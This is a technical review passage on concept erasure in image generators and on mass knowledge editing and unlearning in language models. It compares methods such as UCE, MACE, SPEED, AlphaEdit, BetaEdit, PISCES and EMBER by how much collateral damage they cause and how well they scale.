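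In Sun and colleagues' tests, their rotation method and SPEED performed almost equally well. After 100 erasures, 94.4% of retained celebrities were recognisable with rotation, 92.7% with SPEED and 91.6% with MACE. With 500 images, the gap between rotation and SPEED could be due to chance. Rotation also left slightly fewer erased celebrities recognisable, 3.4% compared with 5.2% for SPEED. Sun and colleagues note that rotation's outputs may fall between concepts instead of matching the substitute.

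None of these celebrity tests checks whether a different prompt could make the model generate the erased person again. Tests on nudity suggest that one might. After SPEED erased nudity, prompts optimised with access to the model's weights still produced it in 75% of attempts. Adding adversarial prompts to the edit reduced this to 45%.

### Damage to concepts that nobody protected

The celebrity test measures retention mainly on concepts that the edits were set to preserve. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that instead measures retention on concepts related to the erased one. They erased one concept at a time with five methods, each with its default retained set, and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still draw the related concepts.

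| Related concepts tested | Before erasure | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists with a similar style | 69.0% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 22.8% |
| Objects that look similar, such as a tiger after erasing "cat" | 85.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Members of the same category, such as a koi after erasing "goldfish" | 92.1% | not compared here | 66.9% | 36.7% |
| The other half of a pair, such as the moon after erasing "sun" | 88.5% | 86.1% | 70.7% | 57.5% |

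Erasing one artist with MACE lowered scores for similar artists by about 20 points. In Li and colleagues' test, erasing 100 celebrities with MACE lowered scores for the retained celebrities by 9.5 points. The two tests use different concepts and classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how similar the retained concepts are to the erased ones, and whether they are protected, can matter more than how many concepts are erased.

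EraseBench also reverses the ranking of UCE and MACE, partly because UCE erased less. Among the objects, the classifier still recognised 41.8% of the erased concepts after UCE and 15.6% after MACE. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, erased more thoroughly than either but did more damage to similar concepts.

The damage to retained concepts depends partly on the substitute. In the formula for a single UCE erasure, the output for every retained concept shifts in proportion to the distance between the target's output and its substitute's. Redirecting "cat" to "car" should therefore disturb other animals more than redirecting it to "dog".

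*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of substitute for each of ten concepts. Unrelated substitutes suppressed the target strongly but did the most damage, both to its neighbours and to concepts in general. Substitutes that overlapped with the target did less damage but left more of the target behind. The best compromise was usually a sibling, which belongs to the same category but lacks the features that define the target. Erasing a concept damaged its neighbours much more than it damaged randomly chosen concepts.

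### Edits that depend on the prompt

A weight edit of this kind applies to every prompt, even those that mention none of the erased concepts. SPM, another method from 2024, adds a trained module for each concept and adjusts its strength by how closely the prompt resembles that concept. In Li and colleagues' test with 10 celebrities erased, 51.8% of the retained celebrities were recognisable with this adjustment and 5.1% without it.

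With 50 celebrities erased, neither version produced a recognisable celebrity. Everyday captions fared far better, with FIDs of 53 with the adjustment and 171 without it. False detections would produce this pattern. A caption about a kitchen resembles none of the erased names, so the modules stay nearly off. The name of a retained celebrity probably resembles several of them, and it switches on more modules as the erase set grows. Puppy features that wrongly respond to an adult dog cause the same problem for conditional edits of activations.

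*HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to generate a separate weight update for each prompt. The network's training examples come from ESD, an older method that fine-tunes the model to erase one concept at a time. If the prompt mentions no erased concept, the update should be close to zero. After training on 14 concepts together, the method had an FID of 17.0, compared with 17.8 for the unedited generator. FID here measures image quality, not distance from the unedited model. Erasing the same 14 concepts one after another with ESD raised the FID to between 171 and 199.

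The better image quality came with modest erasure. On a standard set of risky prompts, the number of exposed body parts that a detector found fell from 621 to 359, about the same as when ESD erased only nudity. The result shows that generating updates prompt by prompt can avoid interference among 14 concepts, but not that the second network could avoid it among hundreds.

Run-time edits can also accumulate damage if they are applied regardless of the prompt. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the activations that respond more strongly to a target than to a harmless prompt and replaces them with stored values. For several targets, it combines the sets of activations and averages the stored values where the sets overlap. The combined set can only grow as targets are added. If each target involved a random 1% of the activations, erasing 100 targets would replace 63% of them.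 The set would grow more slowly if targets shared activations, but averaging their stored values could make each replacement less suitable.

### Comparison with the linear prediction

Erasing s features by orthogonal projection from an evenly spread dictionary in d dimensions removes about s/d of each surviving feature's squared length. With 768 dimensions, this comes to 1.3% for 10 erased features, 6.5% for 50 and 13.0% for 100. The table compares these figures with the drop in the recognition rate for retained celebrities under each method in Li and colleagues' test, as a percentage of the starting rate of 89.7%.

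| | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of squared length, s/d | 1.3% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Recognition lost with UCE | 20.6% | 64.4% | 76.7% |
| Recognition lost with MACE | 2.2% | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| Recognition lost with SPEED | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.6% |

MACE comes surprisingly close to the prediction, but probably by coincidence. In Sun, Yu and colleagues' version of the test, its losses were 0.8%, 4.4% and 6.1%.

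The prediction need not match the results of these edits. It describes a projection that protects no specific concepts, whereas these edits redirect concepts and try to protect a list. With 200 names in 768 dimensions, an exact linear edit could in principle lose nothing. Celebrity names also form a cluster, so their embeddings may span fewer effective dimensions than their number suggests and overlap more than random vectors do.

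Recognition is also a poor measure of how much an embedding's effect has weakened. A face may remain recognisable after the effect weakens by 13%, then become unrecognisable after a slightly larger loss. The linear prediction also covers only one pass through one matrix, while the generator applies the edited layers repeatedly, 20 times per image in Li and colleagues' tests. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far edited generators strayed from the intended result at each step. Formula-based edits and other methods that hadn't trained on the edited model's own intermediate images left substantial errors throughout the process.

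The largest test in both *SPEED* and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* erases 100 concepts. Li and colleagues say that erasing more may require additional mechanisms. By the s + r ≤ d rule, protecting 100 independent embeddings exactly in a 768-dimensional space would leave room to redirect at most 668 others. One fixed matrix could therefore erase thousands of concepts only if their embeddings shared many directions or the edit tolerated some error. The practical limit is probably lower than 668, because each name produces different embeddings in different prompts.

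## Many edits and erasures in language models

Researchers have made thousands of edits to a single language model, many more than the hundred erasures in the largest image-generator tests. Most of these edits replace a stored fact rather than erase it, but they change weight matrices in much the same way as erasures do. The best-known methods break down after between a few hundred and 10,000 edits, while some newer ones still work after 100,000 or more. Tests that erase whole concepts usually remove one at a time, so they are more informative about damage to related knowledge than about how many concepts can be erased at once.

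### How editing one fact changes another

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network with two weight matrices, and editing methods treat the second one, W, as a store of facts. When a model reads "The capital of France is", the word "France" produces a key, which is the vector x that W receives. The layer adds the output Wx, called the value, to the shared activation, where it helps later layers produce "Paris". To make the model answer "Lyon", an edit first uses gradient descent to find a value that produces this answer. It then changes W so that the key for France produces the new value.

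ROME, a method from 2022, makes one such change at a time. Let δ be the difference between the new value and the old one. ROME shifts the output for the edited key xₑ by exactly δ and keeps the total squared shift over all other keys as small as possible. The best change to W has the form δbᵀ, because every row of the matrix poses the same problem on a different scale. The condition on the edited key is then bᵀxₑ = 1, and the output for another key xⱼ shifts by (bᵀxⱼ)δ. The squared shifts add up to ‖δ‖²bᵀCb, where C is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over a large sample of keys. This is smallest when b = C⁻¹xₑ / (xₑᵀC⁻¹xₑ), so the output for key xⱼ shifts by

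p(e, j)δ, where p(e, j) = xₑᵀC⁻¹xⱼ / (xₑᵀC⁻¹xₑ)

The same ratio determines how far UCE moves a retained concept in an image generator. It measures how much two keys overlap after whitening.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a series of edits. Each edit adds its own term, so after T edits the output for an untouched key has shifted by

p(1, j)δ₁ + p(2, j)δ₂ + … + p(T, j)δ_T

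They call this sum the interference term. Later edits also interfere with facts edited earlier in the series, so the oldest edits degrade the most.

Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 dimensions. If whitened keys pointed in random directions, and the δs were equally long and unrelated, the sum after T edits would shift an untouched fact by roughly √(T/14,336) times the length of one δ. That is 0.14 times after 300 edits and 0.84 times after 10,000. By then, an untouched fact would have moved almost as far as an edited one. If the terms all pointed in the same direction, the shift would grow in proportion to T instead of √T.

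Hu and colleagues note that ROME and a later method, MEMIT, made models unusable after dozens or hundreds of consecutive edits. Random overlaps are too small to explain failure after so few edits, so the real overlaps or the δs are probably larger than those in the estimate.

### Facts that share a key

To measure real overlaps, Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. The values peaked sharply at zero and had a heavy tail, so most pairs barely overlapped but a few overlapped strongly.

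The peak became sharper and the tail relatively heavier in larger models of the same family. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis and took a higher value to mean weaker superposition. But kurtosis stays the same if every overlap doubles, so a higher value means the overlap is concentrated in a few pairs, not necessarily that it is smaller. Their maps of individual overlaps are more direct evidence, and these do look cleaner in larger models. A heavy tail means that most facts are safe from any one edit, but a few are almost certain to change with it.

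One such pair is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap exceeded 0.95 in the first layer of four models, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had an overlap of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. Hu and colleagues describe the subjects in such pairs as closely related, but the overlap may arise simply because editing methods take the key from the subject's last token, which is probably the same for both names in each pair. By the first layer, the model has added little context that would distinguish them. Methods usually edit later layers, such as the fifth to ninth in Llama 3 8B, where this problem should be smaller.

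Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Their derivation shows that overlapping keys are enough to cause interference, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

### From hundreds of edits to hundreds of thousands

MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Like UCE, it minimises a weighted sum of the errors on edited and retained keys. AlphaEdit, from 2025, instead confines the change to the null space of the retained keys. Its original tests went up to 3,000 edits.

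Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that the method works at that scale and then continued to 10,000 edits in batches of 100. Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases after 2,000 edits, but in 49%, about chance, after 5,000. Three other models also fell to chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had returned to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%, while GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 3B stayed near chance.

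Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up at around 5,000 edits. A full null space would not explain the recovery, since further edits can't free any directions. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. The loss of general ability is clearer, with Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound sensitive. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) likewise found that AlphaEdit preserved general abilities fairly well early in a run of 10,000 edits but lost more of them later.

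Each AlphaEdit edit leaks slightly into the retained facts, though in theory it shouldn't damage them. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the retained keys usually span the whole space, so AlphaEdit has to use an approximate null space, as image-generator edits often do. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

Their own method, BetaEdit, penalizes this leakage. It also recalculates the approximate null space every 1,000 edits to extend the protection to facts edited earlier. The table shows the share of edits whose new answer was still the model's top choice after 5,000 and 10,000 edits, made one at a time. Liu and colleagues gave all three methods a term that protects earlier edits.

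| Method | Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1%, then 0% | 97.0%, then 93.2% | 74.5%, then 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0%, then 0% | 84.2%, then 0% | 95.9%, then 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0%, then 73.2% | 97.4%, then 96.6% | 96.6%, then 86.0% |

The number of edits a method can handle evidently depends on the model and the facts. By 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT had lost every edit on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, but it kept 93% on the question-answering set ZsRE.

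As with the image generators, general tests can miss much of the damage to items closely related to the edited ones. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B still scored 57.4 on MMLU, compared with 59.0 after 5,000. But its accuracy on facts about subjects closely related to the edited ones had fallen from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two further successors to AlphaEdit for long runs, EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate, and LOKI, which needs no stored memory of earlier edits. Other methods have moved away from the null space altogether:

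- **RLEdit** trains a second network to produce the weight updates. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports stable results for up to 15,000 edits in batches. In Liu and colleagues' test, with one edit at a time, it had lost every edit by 5,000.
- **MEMOIR** stores edits in a separate memory and uses the parts that match the input, much like a conditional edit. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that 87% of edits to Llama 3 still worked after 15,000, with 98% of unrelated answers intact. AlphaEdit was down to 2% after 7,000.
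- **LocFT-BF** fine-tunes a small part of the model, making several passes over all the facts instead of finishing one before starting the next. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports near-perfect success at 100,000 edits with general abilities preserved. In the same test, RLEdit and another method, UltraEdit, lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000.
- **UltraEdit** continually adjusts its updates to the changing state of the model. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable editing for up to two million edits, though without a wider evaluation of the edited model at that scale.
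- **StableEdit** builds on the same idea. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), it outperformed UltraEdit on every measure after 500,000 edits to each of four models, and its lead grew as edits accumulated.

Llama 3 8B can take 100,000 successful edits, even though a single matrix in the model can assign freely chosen values to at most 14,336 independent keys. An edit only has to make the new answer more likely than the alternatives, which many different values can achieve. Edits can also share directions or use several matrices.

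### Overlap, oversized updates and poor locations

The interference from an edit is the overlap between two keys multiplied by δ, so an edit that changes the value more than necessary causes more interference for the same overlap. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that edits often change the value too much. The unedited Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it knew from pretraining, but MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised the probability of edited facts to 75–77%, and a batched version of ROME raised it to 99%.

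Their remedy was to stop the gradient descent as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this raised AlphaEdit's success rate from 72.7% to 88.4% and MEMIT's from 49.7% to 65.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The model also kept its general abilities for longer. The edited facts were the same, so the improvement came from better optimisation and not from choosing facts that overlapped less. Overlap could still be harmful, because stopping early makes δ smaller, which reduces the damage from any overlap.

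Gupta and colleagues also blame the growing norms of the edited matrices. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT had made these norms more than ten times as large and AlphaEdit about twice as large. They argue that the edited layers then produce larger outputs, which drown out information from the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norms of edited matrices in GPT2-XL grew with all four types of editing tested, while those of unedited matrices stayed constant.

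Norm growth and overlap are hard to separate. Even a huge change to W has no effect on a key at right angles to the directions it acts on, so growth can only harm inputs that overlap with the edits. If the change is large enough, though, a slight overlap is enough to cause harm. Gupta and colleagues' full method, ENCORE, combines early stopping with a limit on the norm and completed 10,000 edits without loss on their general tests.

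Protecting earlier edits also limits norm growth. Liu and colleagues prove that it makes the total weight change smaller if no two updates point in opposing directions. They also tested two other restraints, doubling MEMIT's penalty on changes to retained facts and protecting randomly chosen keys instead of those already edited. Both reduced norm growth somewhat but made the edits less successful, so the benefit came from protecting the directions that earlier edits had used.

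Liu and colleagues tested overlap most directly by changing only the token that supplies the key. Edits normally use the subject's last token, which differs from fact to fact. They instead used the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. With earlier edits protected, the success rate for Llama 3 8B after 300 edits was 96.8% with subject tokens and 54.7% with prompt tokens. After 2,000 edits, the rates were 95.6% and zero. The prompt's last token may also be a worse place to store a fact, so overlap might not account for the whole difference.

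Even distinct keys may not prevent edits from interfering with each other. In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed how a series of edits disturbs one edited fact. For every pair of edits, the squared disturbance contains a term that multiplies their overlaps with the fact's key by the inner product of their δs. Small key overlaps can therefore add up if many δs point in similar directions. In GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit had far less key overlap than MEMIT but still lost edits as the run continued. Once the disturbance passes a threshold, DeltaEdit keeps each new δ nearly perpendicular to earlier ones, and Cao and colleagues report higher success rates as a result.

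Some failures have little to do with the number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, and after 2,000 edits the success rates were 49% and 45%, no better than guessing. They offer a likely explanation for each model but did not test either one by correcting the method. Phi-3 merges some weight matrices that other models keep separate, so AlphaEdit may have taken the key from the wrong place. Gemma 2 rescales the edited layer's output before adding it to the shared activation, so later layers don't receive the value that AlphaEdit calculated.

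### Removing a concept's features from the weights

Erasing everything a model knows about Harry Potter would take a great many single-fact edits. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, instead remove the features that represent the concept. Their method, PISCES, relies on the fact that each neuron adds a fixed vector to the shared activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. It edits those vectors in four steps:

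1. Find sparse autoencoder features that promote or suppress words related to the concept, then check them by hand.
2. Use the autoencoder to rewrite each neuron's vector as a sum of features, and select the neurons in which the concept's features are strong.
3. Set those features to negative values.
4. Rebuild the selected vectors from their features and put them back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on eleven concepts, each erased separately, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To check whether the knowledge was really gone, they retrained the edited models on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, with Gemma first and Llama second. RMU and ELM are erasure methods based on fine-tuning.

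| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3, 7.7 | 84.1, 87.6 | 97.2, 99.4 | 51.5, 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8, 8.3 | 77.2, 86.7 | 92.3, 99.3 | 79.4, 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0, 21.2 | 53.9, 71.1 | 89.3, 98.2 | 85.4, 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1, 24.5 | 38.0, 58.7 | 56.9, 92.8 | 52.1, 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5, 73.6 | 40.1, 77.2 | 57.0, 80.7 | 79.5, 102.3 |

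In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally before retraining. Retraining restored nearly everything that RMU had removed, but only about two thirds of the original accuracy after PISCES. Every method damaged knowledge of topics similar to the erased ones more than general knowledge.

The more features PISCES removed for a concept, the lower the model's MMLU score tended to be afterwards (correlation −0.64 across the eleven concepts). Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the likely cause is reconstruction error. PISCES replaces each selected vector with the autoencoder's version of it, which loses whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and more features usually mean more vectors to replace. This damage would occur even if no features overlapped. Keeping the unexplained part of each vector, as *PaCE* does with activations, might avoid it. The sample is small, and the correlation could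 also arise because broad concepts have more features and share more with general knowledge.

Steering with several vectors at once doesn't involve reconstruction error, but the vectors' side effects on a retained feature still add up, fastest when their overlaps with that feature all have the same sign.

Erasure was also more complete when the selected features clearly matched the concept. PISCES did best on concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had precise features, and worse on uranium, for which it lacked them. When erasure is incomplete for this reason, the problem is finding the right features, regardless of their geometry.

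### Erasing the concept from token embeddings too

PISCES and most similar methods leave the token embeddings unchanged, although these starting vectors already contain some knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER to remove that knowledge. EMBER rewrites the embeddings as sums of directions, each shared by only a few tokens, and finds the directions that mainly involve words from text about the concept being erased. It then subtracts those directions from the embeddings of the concept's own tokens and leaves everything else unchanged.

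Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to existing methods and tested 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. CRISP is a fine-tuning method that suppresses sparse autoencoder features. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 2 2B first, then Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 73.3%, 84.4% | 89.2%, 92.4% | – |
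| RMU | 43.4%, 22.8% | 72.4%, 78.0% | 56%, 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9%, 22.2% | 80.8%, 81.6% | 47%, 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9%, 36.9% | 70.9%, 76.6% | 55%, 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2%, 26.9% | 82.0%, 79.2% | 42%, 52% |

EMBER improved both erasure and retention, perhaps because later layers could then be edited less aggressively. In Llama, the erasure that best withstood retraining came from combining EMBER with a method that removes directions from the weights without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the erased concept was 29% after the edit and 35% after retraining.

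The result depended on the choice of direction as well as the choice of tokens. On its own, EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy on the erased concepts to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding lowered it only to 69.6%, and adding random noise to them lowered it only to 76.9%.

The results were less favourable when the models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER to CRISP in Gemma raised accuracy on the erased concepts from 2.1% to 10.1%, although it raised accuracy on similar topics much more, from 41.9% to 69.1%. PISCES, by contrast, mainly suppresses written answers and does poorly on multiple-choice tests, so Suslik and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Its low scores on written questions therefore overstate how much knowledge it removes.

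EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept, and the side effects depend on how specific a token is to that concept. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after EMBER erased Harry Potter. After EMBER erased Valentine's Day, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

### When forgetting some entities affects others

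The entity study in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* measures damage from overlap more directly. It compares two kinds of forgetting request that name the same number of entities. One kind uses entities whose whitened representations strongly overlap with those of certain other entities (a cosine of at least 0.9 in at least one layer), and the other uses entities chosen at random. A second language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the edited model could still define, categorise and describe each entity.

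Forgetting the overlapping entities lowered the scores of the others, which were not meant to be forgotten, by 0.331 on average. The random requests lowered those scores by 0.052. Unrelated entities lost 0.082 and 0.027 respectively. The averages cover two models, three subject areas and two forgetting methods. In the worst case, a score fell from 0.850 to 0.281, below that of the entities the model was supposed to forget. The damaged answers were often fluent, as when one model described Australia as a science fiction action film.

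This is stronger evidence for overlap than a correlation would be, because the random requests control for the amount of editing. They don't control for how thoroughly the model forgot the entities in each request, so that could explain some of the difference. The similarity between the overlapping entities also depended on context. When their names appeared alone, their cosine was 0.9996 in the layers where the overlap was found, but within questions it averaged only 0.26, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

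Gentler training didn't solve the problem, because any setting that left the unrequested entities intact also failed to erase the requested ones. As the number of passes over the data rose from one to eight, the loss grew from 0.066 to 0.855 for the unrequested entities and from 0.033 to 0.800 for the requested ones.

The study's defence leaves the forgetting step unchanged and adds protection before and after it. Beforehand, it checks which protected entities overlap with the request. Afterwards, it retrains the model on those entities while pushing the representations of the protected and forgotten entities apart. It also removes any part of the update that would bring back the forgotten entities.

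In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score of the unrequested entities fell from 0.84 to 0.42 after forgetting and returned to 0.78 with the defence. The requested entities' average fell from 0.81 to 0.40 and rose to 0.56 with the defence. The defence therefore repaired about 85% of the collateral damage but also undid about 40% of the intended forgetting. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the defence restored the requested entities much less, but the forgetting had also been weaker.

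Pushing the representations apart helped the defence. In a test on one of the harder cases, leaving this step out raised the requested entities' score from 0.367 to 0.450 and barely changed the protected entities' score. With the full defence, the overlap within questions fell to about 0.03, similar to that of unrelated pairs. Reducing overlap made it easier to restore one group without the other, as the interference formula would predict, though the other parts of the defence accounted for much of the effect.
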